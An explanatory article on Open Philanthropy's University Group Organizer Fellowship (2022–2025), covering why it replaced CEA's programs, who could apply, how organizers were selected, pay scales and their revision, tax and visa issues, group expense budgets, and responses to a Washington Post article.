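# Open Philanthropy's University Group Organizer Fellowship: eligibility, pay, group funding and how the terms changed

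## Why Open Philanthropy began paying student organizers in 2022

The University Group Organizer Fellowship was a grant program that paid people to run university student groups and covered the groups' expenses. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran it from 2022 to July 2025. Many of the groups focused on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Others focused on AI safety, which concerns the risks of advanced AI, or on related subjects. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million for organizers at universities including Ateneo de Manila and Cambridge.

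Such a group runs much like other student societies. Organizers put up posters, run an introductory course, invite speakers and talk with members about what to do after graduation. Funders cared most about these career conversations. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that paid EA student organizers before Open Philanthropy did, argued in 2021 that university is the last time most people seriously consider so many careers. It made this argument in *A huge opportunity for impact*, an advertisement for the main program that the fellowship later replaced.

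### The programs that the fellowship replaced

CEA had at first supported organizers through Community Building Grants, which ran for a year at a time. By its own account, these had served university organizers poorly. Some grantees had only part-time funding and needed a second job, and some feared losing both their income and a meaningful career if they fell short of unclear standards. At selected leading universities, which it called focus universities, CEA replaced the grants with jobs. Campus Specialists were CEA employees with at least two years' job security and a US starting salary of $66,900 to $80,000 for someone with no work experience. Each was to build a "Campus Centre" with an office and full-time staff, and CEA hoped for at least a dozen of these centres by 2024. Students could take a paid Campus Specialist Internship, part-time during their studies.

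CEA closed both programs in 2022. Its groups team had been trying to serve focus universities, newly founded university groups, and city and national groups, and demand for basic services at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year. Hiring took up time that the team's head would rather have spent on campuses. Organizers had asked for more management, so CEA gave them weekly remote calls, but these helped less than it had hoped. CEA also suspected that it had discouraged other people from trying things by appearing to "own" the whole field. It called the closure a tactical shift in funding source and said it still thought the work could have a very high impact.

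Organizers' ratings supported the same conclusion. In January 2022, CEA asked two groups of organizers to rate the support they had received, from CEA and from others, on a scale of 1 to 7. The results for both groups are in the appendix headed *Jan 2022 survey of Oxford/Cambridge/Stanford organizers*.

| Kind of support | Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford | Organizers of earlier-stage groups |
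|---|---|---|
| All CEA support, average | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| All other support, average | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| One-to-one calls with CEA | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| One-to-one calls with the Global Challenges Project, another body supporting student groups | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| CEA's funding for Campus Specialist interns | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund | 5.8 | 5.9 |

CEA's averages are 82% and 89% of the others', and the "about 85%" it quoted when it announced the closure falls between them. The gap is less than one point on the scale, and part of it may come from the questionnaire. CEA split its own services into 13 items and everyone else's into 8, which may have lowered the score of each of its items, and some of its retreats were meant for less involved organizers than the ones who answered. The gap alone would be a weak reason to close a program, but the pattern within the scores fits what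 CEA did next. Organizers rated CEA's calls low and grants from outside CEA high, and CEA handed the funding to a grantmaker while encouraging other organizations to provide the advice.

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the EA movement, was another source of pay for organizers. In August 2022 it too withdrew, and stopped taking applications from any university group that could apply to Open Philanthropy instead. Its managers had been short of capacity for months. They also thought that student organizers influence the movement's culture so much that a funder with time to think about strategy should make the decisions, even if that funder proved more selective. The fund acknowledged that organizers would lose the monthly check-ins that came with its grants. It also acknowledged that with one funder making more of the decisions, errors would be more correlated,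 since an applicant whom Open Philanthropy misjudged would have fewer places to get a second opinion. The fund still accepted applications for projects spanning several universities, from students who wanted money to build their own skills, and from groups outside Open Philanthropy's scope.

CEA, for its part, went on making small grants for group expenses and running its University Group Accelerator Program, a coaching scheme for new groups that included a stipend. For the organizer of an established group who wanted pay, Open Philanthropy was now the main place to ask. (Funding for EA groups later went back to CEA.)

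### What the fellowship offered

Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who worked on the program at Open Philanthropy, explained in an August 2022 post on the EA Forum how it differed from what CEA had done. First, organizers could apply from any college or university in the world, apart from a few jurisdictions where Open Philanthropy found it too sensitive or too difficult to make grants. Second, as well as EA, a group could be about AI safety, forecasting, rationality (how to reason and decide better), existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) or longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority). Third, Open Philanthropy would provide money but no mentorship or retreats, at least to begin with, and would refer organizers who wanted those to CEA's accelerator, the Global Challenges Project and others.

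Individual grants also changed in scale, though the post emphasized this less. CEA's specialists were full-time employees, while the typical fellowship recipient was a student working part-time. Bergal wrote in the comments that most of the fellowship's grants so far had paid for 15 hours of organizer time a week or less. She added that Open Philanthropy would fund any number of organizers in one group.

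Open Philanthropy launched the Century Fellowship at the same time. This selective two-year award started at $100,000 a year and funded people early in their careers to work full-time on almost any project meant to improve the long-term future. Some Century Fellows supported student groups, but the University Group Organizer Fellowship paid only for work on a group. It stayed open after Open Philanthropy closed the Century Fellowship to applications in September 2023.

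Zabel gave several reasons for going beyond EA groups. The money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, and Zabel doubted that someone starting afresh with a convincing account of the risks from AI would choose EA's style of philosophical argument as the best way to recruit. That approach seemed natural to most people already working on longtermist projects because they had arrived through it themselves. Plenty of people already think human extinction would be terrible and worth preventing, "no fancy philosophy needed". Many people associate EA with cost-effectiveness and global poverty, which Zabel did not think were obviously the best associations for this work. Groups also tend to be strongest when their organizers know and care about the subject, and organizers' interests differ. Bergal added that few non-EA groups of this kind existed, so trying some would be informative.

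### The case for paying well

Zabel wanted to make community building "a highly compelling career path". In Zabel's account, strong organizers do difficult work at a young age. They lead discussions on hard subjects with very bright people, manage their peers, run large events and handle personal conflicts, mostly without a manager and while studying for a degree. They also have other offers, often with more prestige and security. Open Philanthropy had heard many anecdotes about promising people put off by low pay, some of whom went on to do things it considered less valuable. Bergal thought that funding generally leads people to do better work and shows others that organizing does not require huge sacrifices.

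One student who commented on the post was less sure that pay mattered so much. The student had known organizers in other causes who worked far more than 40 hours a week unpaid, and some who were willing to be arrested. But the student had also often seen competent organizers leave for the first part-time job that came along, because the people around them put career progress ahead of social causes. Pay might do more to keep good organizers than to motivate them.

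Zabel based her case that groups were worth funding on Open Philanthropy's research into how people had come to work on the projects it valued most. Respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit they assigned to EA and related sources for their career paths. Student groups accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of that share, or roughly 4–5% of the total.

These figures fit Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, in which university groups received 64% or 76% of the credit given to groups of any kind, depending on the weighting. Respondents rated 34 organizations, pieces of writing and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them in having a positive impact. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and hindrance earned the equivalent negative scores. In one version of the results, staff and advisers also weighted each respondent by their best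 guess at the value of that person's career. An even split among 34 items would give each about 3%, and Open Philanthropy reported that none got over 10%, so 6–7% is a high share. It may even be an underestimate, because local and student groups ranked fourth or seventh when respondents chose from a list, but first or tied for first when they named their influences without one.

The sample is a bigger problem. Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited 242 people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable, and 217 responded. That response rate is excellent, but Eli Rose called this selection a big limitation in *Introduction & Takeaways*, because the survey would have missed anyone whom a student group had driven away entirely. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that this was part of how the group had affected them. If that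 is typical, some of the benefit of funding a group goes to the organizer rather than the members.

The survey is also in tension with the decision to fund groups anywhere. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44–53% of the credit given to groups of all kinds. Open Philanthropy warned against reading too much into this, because those groups were older than most and had had more time to influence people. Still, the case for student groups in general relied heavily on these four, at universities that CEA's selective approach would have covered anyway.

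Zabel then considered the value of better pay. Group results varied a good deal even among top universities, which suggested that moderate differences between organizers might matter a lot. Zabel was "pretty confident" that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the cost, setting aside the other risks, if it made the group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling. A middling group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

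The post does not work the sum through, but it is short. Take one organizer who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks a year:

15 hours × 30 weeks × $15 extra an hour = $6,750 a year

$6,750 ÷ 0.05 = $135,000

So the raise breaks even if the funder values a year of a very strong group at $135,000 more than a year of a median one. If three such organizers all got the raise and it added the same 5 points in total, the break-even difference would be $405,000. If one organizer's raise added only 1 point, it would be $675,000.

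Even these sums were small by the valuations EA funders used at the time. In its 2021 advertisement, CEA assumed that each highly engaged graduate of a Campus Centre would create an extra $2 million of value a year. Over a 40-year career, discounted at 20% a year, that made each graduate worth around $8 million, before a several-fold reduction for what they would have done anyway. With a fivefold reduction, each would still be worth $1.6 million, and a very strong group would need to produce only one more such person than a median group every twelve years to justify the raise for a single organizer. CEA's numbers were rough guesses about full-time staff at top universities. Open Philanthropy kept its own estimates private, partly because they contained sensitive judgments about the value of different kinds of work.

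The weak point of the calculation is the 5 percentage points, which Zabel offered as a supposition. The 2020 survey did not measure how pay affects the quality of a group. Every organizer gets the raise, including those who would have worked just as hard for $20 or for nothing, so any gain must come from the few cases where pay changes who organizes or how well they do it. The calculation also omits the staff time needed to assess applications and whatever else the same money could have bought. It counts only one year, although a strong group may well recruit good successors, which would favor the raise. It also assumes that higher pay can only improve the pool of organizers. Zabel did not claim to know that the effect would appear, and called the policy an experiment "worth trying for a few years".

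### The risks that Bergal and Zabel named

More generous funding might attract people who wanted the money but did not share the funder's aims. Zabel had no objection in principle to mercenary motives, since Open Philanthropy was "funding work, not feelings". But an organizer's achievements are hard to measure, and Open Philanthropy had limited capacity to check them. People who believed in the goals seemed less likely to leave for a better offer or quietly turn the group to another purpose. Zabel hoped that with a larger staff, Open Philanthropy would rarely fund the wrong people. This risk affects the $20-to-$35 sum, because each organizer drawn in by the money alone makes the 5 points harder to reach.

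Paying students well to run a club could also look frivolous, particularly in a movement known for its focus on cost-effectiveness. Zabel preferred to explain unusual decisions openly rather than avoid them for fear of criticism. Zabel also thought the problem would be milder for AI safety groups, because people associate AI safety with the well-paid technology industry and those groups don't implicitly claim to be the best use of money.

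Zabel had a weaker answer to the risk of giving organizers too little support. Open Philanthropy was new to this work and had assigned fewer staff to it than CEA had, so slow decisions and some damaging early mistakes seemed likely. Zabel was confident that the team would catch up or help others fill the gap. The fellowship left much of the support to others, since it didn't include mentorship and the EA Infrastructure Fund's check-ins ended the same month.

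Bergal added that Open Philanthropy might be wrong about whom to fund. It might decide that it had worried too much about weak organizers putting good people off, and should have funded more organizers. Or it might find that its bar had been too low, and that poor organizers had damaged the trust that let people in the movement work together quickly.

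## Who could apply and how applications were decided

Open Philanthropy set few formal limits on who could apply, so it chose mostly by judging each organizer. Students and non-students could apply to direct or support a group, part-time or full-time. They did not need experience. Bergal told applicants in August 2022 that experience could be a plus but was generally not the main factor, and Open Philanthropy kept almost the same wording on its program page into 2025.

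Applicants did not need a group either. According to an early version of the program page, people could apply without a particular university in mind. Open Philanthropy later offered to suggest places during the evaluation.

Location ruled out few applicants. Bergal encouraged groups in every country to apply and let Open Philanthropy decide whether it could make a grant there. If it could not, it could sometimes put them in touch with another funder. One first-year student in Singapore had nearly ruled himself out because a note on the program page seemed to exclude the country. Bergal explained that the note was left over from an older page about CEA's grants for city and national groups, and deleted it. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy listed more than 100 places where it had supported groups. These included Harvard, Oxford, the National University of Singapore, Lupane State University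 in Zimbabwe and Hanoi University of Science and Technology, as well as a few city groups, such as Effective Altruism Munich. The list gave no amounts for individual places, so a small share of them may have received most of the money.

### Which subjects counted

According to the program's early page, a group's subject had to be "relevant to improving the long-term future". Rationality, existential risk and EA all qualified, as did "specific cause areas". When the EA Infrastructure Fund began sending university groups to Open Philanthropy in August 2022, it gave a fuller list that added longtermism, forecasting, biosecurity, risks from advanced AI, policy on transformative technology, and groups for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten.

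By December 2024, Open Philanthropy had changed the wording to topics "relevant to preventing global catastrophic risks" and named advanced AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, effective altruism, and forecasting. It specified that AI groups could focus on technical research or on governance and policy. The change probably came after November 2023, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) last updated a funding guide that still used the older wording.

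The two versions overlapped heavily in practice. Existential risk groups fitted both, and AI and biosecurity had presumably counted as "specific cause areas" before they were listed separately. Rationality groups, however, would now have to show that their subject was relevant to catastrophic risks. There may have been few such groups, as Rose wrote in December 2024 that the vast majority of the fellowship's funding outside EA groups went to groups focused on AI safety.

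Effective altruism (EA) groups fit awkwardly under both wordings, because many of them give much of their attention to present-day poverty or farm animals. Bergal and Zabel said at launch that they would fund EA groups even if their focus was mainly "neartermist", meaning on present and near-future problems. But the EA Infrastructure Fund thought that a group devoted to global health and development, or to effective giving, might fall outside the fellowship, though no such group had ever applied to the fund. An EA group whose members cared mostly about malaria could therefore apply, while a global health society with the same members might have had to go elsewhere. The fund planned to refer animal welfare groups to the Animal Welfare Fund.

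### How many hours an organizer had to work

Open Philanthropy used three hour figures at different times and for different purposes.

| Hours | What the figure meant | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 a semester | Anyone organizing this much should "strongly consider applying" | Bergal's advice, August 2022 |
| 10 a semester | Minimum for someone applying for a stipend | Later program page, in force by December 2024 |
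| 10 a week | Below this, a group leader could request the organizer's stipend in the leader's own application | Bergal's advice, August 2022, and the later program page |

Organizers who planned to work at least 10 hours a week had to fill out their own applications, but those working less could still get money. The minimum was 10 hours a semester, which is 40 minutes a week over a 15-week semester.

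In the comments on a post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (2024), an organizer with an Open Philanthropy grant wrote that Open Philanthropy had not funded anyone working under 10 hours a week, at least when that organizer applied. Another commenter quoted the program page to show otherwise. CEA's 2023 guide may have added to the confusion by recommending the fellowship to organizers who worked more than the 5–7 hours a week that CEA's own accelerator paid for. A student who worked three hours a week could easily have concluded that neither program was meant for them.

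Bergal advised groups with several leaders to have all of them apply. If some worked 10 hours a week or less, it might be quicker for one leader to include the others.

### The application and the decision

Applicants used the same form whether they wanted a stipend, group expenses or both. All gave some background and could list references. To request a stipend, they estimated their weekly hours, named a group or the kinds of group they would like to work on, and described their planned role and any relevant experience. To request expenses, they described the group and its plans for the coming term, how much money they wanted and what they would spend it on.

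Open Philanthropy's 2025 form, *University Group Funding*, had more detailed questions. By then, graduate students were the only students who could request stipends. Applicants described the group's purpose and activities in one or two paragraphs and gave its number of "engaged members", meaning people who were currently in a reading group, fellowship or project, or who engaged with the club at least once every two weeks. Applicants also listed the group's leaders, any funding from the past two years and any other funders they had approached. Open Philanthropy recommended spending less than an hour on the application because it thought extra time was unlikely to affect the result, and it noted that time spent planning how to make the group go well could be worth far more.

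If an application passed the first screening, Open Philanthropy might ask for written or video answers to further questions, or invite the applicant to an interview with a staff member. Each application had a primary evaluator. In August 2022 the evaluators were Bergal, Zabel, Rose, Bastian Stern and Kasey Shibayama. They generally consulted references or advisers, including staff at other organizations, and relied on them most when the team knew less about an applicant's subject. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, approved Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy shared applications with some outside advisers by default, but the 2025 form had a separate field for anything applicants wanted only Open Philanthropy staff to see.

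References were optional, but according to the 2025 form, they could improve the chances of funding and speed up the evaluation. Because the form was so short, a good reference may have been some of the best evidence an evaluator had. That would have favored students who already knew people in EA or AI safety over someone starting the first group in their country. One commenter on the launch post had suggested a referral system, partly because an 18-year-old who had just taken over a group might feel presumptuous asking for pay. Bergal replied that the program had no explicit referral system but did take references into account.

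Open Philanthropy accepted applications all year and aimed to decide within six weeks if applicants answered its questions promptly. CEA's 2023 guide put the usual wait at three to six weeks. The responsible team, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building (GCRCB), had a longer normal target of eight weeks, according to Open Philanthropy's *What to expect when applying for a grant from the GCRCB team*. Applicants could ask for a faster decision, but after approval the grants staff still had to complete their checks and generally needed at least five business days to process a grant. For group expenses that could not wait, Open Philanthropy referred applicants to CEA's rapid funding, which took a few days.

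On the 2025 form, applicants also agreed that, if funded, they would review CEA's guidance on community health and member wellbeing, which Open Philanthropy expected to be useful to AI safety and other non-EA groups too. They also agreed that, if funded to run an event with overnight stays, they would read CEA's advice on retreats and have a code of conduct. The code had to cover sexual misconduct and include a contact for any problems, and organizers had to bring it to participants' attention.

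### What Bergal looked for in an organizer

Bergal published the criteria that she weighed most heavily in funding decisions:

- being truth-seeking and open-minded
- understanding the group's subject well, or being aware of the gaps in one's understanding
- having enough social skill that people would not find the organizer very off-putting, which she called a much lower bar than being friendly or outgoing
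- genuinely caring about the group

The last criterion was missing at first. A reader of the launch post objected that the list brought to mind "really nice, friendly, hardworking philosophers" who did not behave any more ethically than other people. Bergal agreed that organizers should care about their group's objectives and added the criterion, though she noted that this could differ from being altruistic, especially outside EA groups. She assumed that people who did not meet it would mainly be organizing for the money, and she wanted to try hard to screen them out. Selection in practice was therefore stricter than Zabel's position, which tolerated mercenary motives in principle.

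Bergal also listed qualities that were nice to have: taking ideas seriously, conscientiousness, ambition, friendliness, good judgment about which activities to run, and being sharp in conversation. She didn't treat ambition as essential because an ambitious organizer with a weak grasp of the subject could do more damage than an unambitious one, by misrepresenting important ideas to more people. This might put off some promising students for good and could harm the wider community's culture. She preferred a group to have a small core of members who discussed ideas in depth than to put most of its effort into attracting more people, though she thought outreach was still worth substantial time, especially at the start of the year.

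When a commenter asked which of the two qualities she would improve in existing organizers if she could pick only one, Bergal chose truth-seeking and said the choice did not feel very close. This was partly because EA had recently pushed ambition hard, so student organizers were already thinking big. By contrast, she wished organizers of local rationality groups were more ambitious. She suspected that she felt more strongly about this than others in the field and that Zabel might disagree, so another evaluator may have weighed the same applicant differently.

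Bergal relaxed the standards for truth-seeking and understanding in three situations, including when the applicant would do mainly operational work and have little contact with students. Another was when the group had other core organizers who did well on both standards and were keen to have the applicant on the team. This fit the rule that let leaders request stipends for part-time colleagues, since the leader was in effect vouching for them.

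She was also more lenient with groups in geographically and culturally remote places, such as countries with few English speakers or little existing activity on the long-term future, because making people aware of the ideas could do more good there, a better organizer was less likely to come along in the next few years, and a weak one would have less effect on the culture of the wider community. But if nobody better is likely to appear for years, a poor organizer may be the only person students there hear about the subject from, so leniency was riskier for the new community than for the existing one.

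### How many applicants got funding

At launch, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly for the fellowship, or 60%. Bergal said this was because most applicants so far had met her conditions. Later in August 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68% and its own rate for university groups at just under 85%.

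The 60% and 68% figures are probably not the same measure taken a few weeks apart. For the rate to rise from 47 of 78 to 68%, Open Philanthropy would have had to approve the next 19 organizers in a row. One figure may count organizers and the other applications, or the fund may have included people Open Philanthropy had assessed another way.

By either figure, Open Philanthropy's rejection rate was between two and three times the fund's. Some of that gap could come from who applied, since Open Philanthropy had invited a wider range of groups. But the fund had expected Open Philanthropy to be more selective, and admitted that it endorsed this partly out of deference to Open Philanthropy's judgment. All these rates date from the program's early months, so they are weak evidence of an applicant's chances in 2023 or 2024.

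### Reapplying, past work and renewal

Rejected applicants could reapply with no official waiting period, but Open Philanthropy generally would not reevaluate someone within three months of their last application unless they indicated that something significant had changed. It advised people not to delay a first application, because waiting a month would very rarely make a difference.

However, organizers could lose money by waiting to apply. By December 2024, Open Philanthropy said it would not pay for past work and asked people to apply before they began organizing. Given the six-week target, a student who wanted a decision by the start of September needed to apply around mid-July. Taken literally, the instruction would also have excluded volunteers who were already running a group. In 2022, Bergal had specifically urged such people to apply, so the policy was probably meant to exclude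 only the hours they had already worked.

According to CEA's 2023 guide, organizers' grants lasted one or two semesters and group-expense grants up to a year, so anyone who stayed in the role longer would have needed more than one grant. Rose expected the last undergraduate stipends to run to the end of the 2024–25 academic year. Neither the program pages nor the 2025 form set out a separate procedure for renewals. Returning organizers presumably filled out the ordinary form, which in 2025 asked about previous funding and the outcome of their last application to Open Philanthropy. Since the fellowship had no monthly check-ins, an evaluator considering a second grant may have had little information beyond the organizer's own account of the group and any references.

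## What organizers and groups were paid, 2022 to 2024

Open Philanthropy used two pay scales for organizers in these years. On its original program page, it quoted annual ranges for full-time work and pro-rated them for part-time organizers. On the revised page, it quoted an hourly rate for part-time organizers and a monthly baseline for full-time ones. The table also shows the original ranges as hourly rates, assuming full-time work is 40 hours a week all year, or 2,080 hours.

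| Organizer | Original scale, full-time per year | Original scale, per hour | Revised scale, part-time per hour | Revised scale, full-time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US undergraduates | $45,000–80,000 | $21.63–38.46 | $21–27 | $5,500–7,000 |
| Others in the US | $60,000–95,000 | $28.85–45.67 | $25–32 | $5,500–7,000 |
| UK undergraduates | £31,800–47,800 | £15.29–22.98 | £15–19 | £4,000–5,000 |
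| Others in the UK | £35,800–55,900 | £17.21–26.88 | £18–23 | £4,000–5,000 |

Within these ranges, the exact amount depended on the cost of living in the organizer's city, the role, and the person's experience or track record. The original page also listed the university as a factor, but the revised page did not.

The original scale was still in force in July 2023, when the Washington Post reported its top figure for undergraduates. It probably lasted until at least that November, when the Centre for Effective Altruism updated a funding guide that listed the same ranges, though those figures may have been out of date. The revised scale was in force by 13 December 2024, when a commenter on Rose's *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (2024) quoted the new part-time rates and called them "somewhat lower" than those on an earlier version of the page.

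### What the revision changed

The top of the pay range fell by 30% for all part-time organizers in the US. The bottom hardly changed for undergraduates and fell by 13% for the others. The top fell less in the UK, by 17% for undergraduates and 14% for everyone else, and the bottom rose slightly for non-undergraduates.

Take a US undergraduate who organizes for 10 hours a week over a 30-week academic year:

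10 hours × 30 weeks = 300 hours

Original scale: 300 × $21.63 to 300 × $38.46 = about $6,490 to $11,540

Revised scale: 300 × $21 to 300 × $27 = $6,300 to $8,100

Under the revised scale, this student would have earned about $190 less at the bottom of the range and $3,440 less at the top. A student working the same hours in the UK would have earned about £4,590 to £6,890 under the original scale and £4,500 to £5,700 under the revised one.

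Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of hours it used for pro-rating. A figure below 2,080 would make the original hourly rates higher and the cut larger. However, the original ranges showed where funding would start, while the revised ones described what part-time organizers "typically" received. If few undergraduates were ever paid close to $38 an hour, actual pay may have fallen much less than the published maximum. The $35 an hour that Bergal and Zabel used to illustrate the case for higher pay was within the original range for US undergraduates but above both of the revised part-time ranges.

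Full-time organizers earned more, with a revised US baseline of $66,000 to $84,000 over 12 months. This was close to the $66,900 to $80,000 that CEA had once offered its Campus Specialists. Work that needed particular technical expertise, in AI or another field, could add up to 25%, which would bring the top of the baseline to $105,000, and experience could raise pay further. The UK baseline was £48,000 to £60,000 a year, and its low end was £12,200 above the original minimum for non-undergraduates.

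Under the original scale, part-time and full-time organizers with the same background earned the same hourly rate. The revised full-time range started at about $32 an hour in the US and £23 in the UK, almost exactly where the part-time range for non-undergraduates ended. Open Philanthropy had in effect begun to pay full-time organizers a higher hourly rate, and it had lowered the maximum that a part-time student could normally expect.

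The hourly rates were also easier to understand. One reader on the EA Forum calculated a rate of about £50 an hour from the original UK range for undergraduates by assuming 15 hours of work a week, when the true rate was between £15 and £23. Bergal had explained in August 2022 that the "full-time-equivalent" figures were the pay for full-time work, and that she did not expect undergraduates to organize for 40 hours a week. She agreed that the program page did not make this clear early enough and promised to change it.

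### Health insurance and time for learning

Full-time fellows in the US also received a health insurance stipend, originally $14,050 a year. Of this, $10,000 was for insurance, including dental and vision cover, and $4,050 was a "tax gross-up" to cover the tax on the stipend. These amounts imply a tax rate of about 29%.

On the revised page, Open Philanthropy listed the stipend as $10,000 but kept the old footnote about an additional $4,050. It may have stopped covering the tax, or it may only have left the tax payment out of the listed amount. If it stopped covering the tax, a fellow taxed at the same rate would have had about $7,100 left for insurance. Few fellows would have noticed either way, because most worked part-time and were not eligible for the stipend.

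By December 2024, fellows could also spend up to 10% of their grant time learning about their group's subject or developing related skills. For the undergraduate in the example above, that meant up to 30 hours, or $630 to $810 of the stipend. An organizer of an AI safety group might read machine learning papers on interpreting language models, while an EA organizer might review research on neglected global problems and sketch careers that could help solve them. Writing relevant blog posts also counted, but introductory or low-quality material did not.

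### Lump-sum grants, tax and visas

Open Philanthropy generally paid a stipend as a single grant to the individual. Fellows were not its employees or contractors, and it used the hourly rate to set the size of the grant in advance, based partly on the average weekly hours the organizer expected to work. The published terms included no adjustment for organizers who worked more or fewer hours than planned. The Century Fellowship, by contrast, had a formula for how much money fellows should return if they left early.

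Fellows had no employer to deduct tax, so they had to work out what they owed and set aside enough of the grant to pay it. The gross-up on the health stipend suggests that Open Philanthropy expected its full-time US fellows to owe tax. EA Funds, which includes the EA Infrastructure Fund, published general guidance for its own grantees in *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* (EV is Effective Ventures, its parent charity at the time.) According to EA Funds, many countries tax a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income, and many treat a grant that covers only project expenses differently. This guidance is more useful to a full-time organizer than to a student with a stipend of a few thousand dollars, whose tax would depend on the country and any other income.

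Group expenses could complicate an organizer's taxes too. If a group had no legal entity, the money for its food, books and retreats could go into an organizer's personal bank account. The organizer might then have had to keep records showing that several thousand dollars were not income. Kairos, the AI safety nonprofit that took over funding for AI safety student groups in July 2025, replaced these payments with a spending card, partly to "simplify organizers' tax situations".

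International students in the US faced further rules. The University of Virginia's *FIN-012*, a policy on scholarship and fellowship payments, says that under federal rules the payer generally withholds 30% of the taxable part of such a payment to a nonresident, or 14% if the recipient is on a student visa such as an F-1 or J-1, unless a tax treaty exempts it. At the 14% rate, the payer would withhold $882 from a fully taxable stipend of $6,300. But these rates are for scholarships and fellowships, and Open Philanthropy's stipends may not have qualified, despite the program's name, because recipients got them in return for organizing.

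These students' bigger worry was whether they could accept a stipend at all. According to the Harvard International Office's *Working in the U.S. as a Student*, students on F-1 or J-1 visas generally need authorization before starting paid work off campus, and a stipend can count as pay. Working for an outside organization from a dorm room or library does not count as on-campus employment. F-1 students cannot work off campus in their first year. After that, one kind of authorization requires the work to be an integral part of the curriculum, and another requires it to relate directly to the student's degree. A computer science student running an AI safety group might have met the second requirement more easily than a history student running an EA group.

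Declining the stipend would not necessarily have solved the problem, because the Harvard International Office also warns students not to volunteer for a position that is normally paid. An unpaid international student might also have needed advice if other organizers of the same group received stipends. The office acknowledges that US immigration regulations do not clearly define employment, so whether organizing counted as employment could depend on the details of the grant and the role.

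Open Philanthropy gave no rule about visas on its program pages. It asked on the 2025 application form whether applicants were in the US on a visa, apparently only to speed up payment. A careful student on a visa would have asked the university's international office before accepting a grant.

### What group expenses covered

Groups could use their expense money for most of what a student society normally buys, and for some things that few societies can afford. The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2023 guide gave these examples:

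- posters, banners, stickers, shirts and other promotional material
- books to give away to students
- food for meetings, events, recruitment stalls, retreats and one-to-one conversations
- venues and travel for retreats, including for professionals and for students from other universities
- software subscriptions and equipment for events
- fees and travel expenses for speakers

Books and food were also the main costs of the discussion courses at the center of many groups' activities. Groups often call these courses "fellowships", but their participants are not fellows of Open Philanthropy's program.

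Open Philanthropy said on both the original and revised pages that grants for group expenses commonly ranged from $2,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on the group's needs. CEA's grants for group expenses were usually between $2,000 and $8,000 in 2023. After Open Philanthropy stopped accepting applications from EA groups, its 2025 page listed a common range of $2,000 to $10,000, with some larger groups needing more.

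Open Philanthropy's money was also more flexible. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) noted in December 2024 that it was not tied to specific expenses, whereas CEA's guidelines specified amounts for particular items. A group that cancelled its retreat could presumably spend the money on a speaker or more books without asking for a new grant. This left the organizer, often a student with little budgeting experience, responsible for spending the money well.

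### The Washington Post's figures and Open Philanthropy's reply

The fellowship's pay reached a much wider audience in July 2023 through Nitasha Tiku's Washington Post article on the growth of AI safety on campuses, "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". Lizka (2023) opened a discussion of the article on the EA Forum on 5 July with a summary, *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. According to the version reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, an undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 toward health insurance, and a group could receive another $100,000 a year for expenses.

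The $80,000 was the correct maximum for US undergraduates on the original scale, but only for full-time work. Open Philanthropy replied that a student who took a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city might receive that much, and that most of its grants to organizers were far smaller. Most grants were for 15 hours a week or less, and an undergraduate who worked 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would have received about $17,300 even at the highest rate. The $14,500 for health insurance was probably meant to be $14,050.

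Open Philanthropy also replied that nearly all the groups it funded had budgets well below $100,000. As a typical example, it gave the budget of one American organizer:

| Item | Approximate cost per year | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Annual retreat | $3,000 | 40% |
| Food at events | $2,800 | 37% |
| Books and other reading material | $1,500 | 20% |
| Digital services, such as Zoom | $200 | 3% |
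| Total | $7,500 | 100% |

A single retreat cost this group more than a year of food at its events. This is one budget, and the funder picked it to answer a critical article, so it is not strong evidence about the average group. But $7,500 is near the lower end of the usual range of $2,000 to $40,000 and within the $2,000 to $8,000 that CEA usually granted. A typical group may therefore not have needed the higher sums that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay.

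The $100,000 for group expenses probably came from the Century Fellowship. Open Philanthropy automatically offered that amount each year to Century Fellows who supported student groups, and would consider requests for more. The University Group Organizer Fellowship's program pages listed $40,000 as the top of the usual range. If Tiku combined the terms of the two programs, very few people could have received the combined package, because Century Fellows had to work full-time and Open Philanthropy accepted undergraduates only in exceptional circumstances. But Open Philanthropy did not dispute the figure in its reply, so an earlier version of the organizer fellowship's page may have included it.

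Tiku had also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy said that figure was its total spending on AI over eight years, and that less than 5% of it had gone to student-oriented activities such as groups and courses. That puts the student share below about $25 million.

### Total spending and where it went

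Between 2022 and April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5,873,322 to members of the fellowship (Open Philanthropy, 2024). That would have paid 73 full-time organizers $80,000 each for one year. The US undergraduate in the earlier example would have received about $9,000 at the middle of the original scale, and the total would have covered roughly 650 stipends of that size. Neither number is an estimate of how many people Open Philanthropy paid, because it did not publish the number of grants or how much of the total was for group expenses.

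The list of places where Open Philanthropy supported groups has 122 entries, but six appear to repeat a university already listed under a slightly different name. If the money had been split equally among the remaining 116, each would have received about $51,000 over the whole period. Forty-one of these places were in the US, 15 in the UK, 13 in the Netherlands, five in Africa and three in Latin America.

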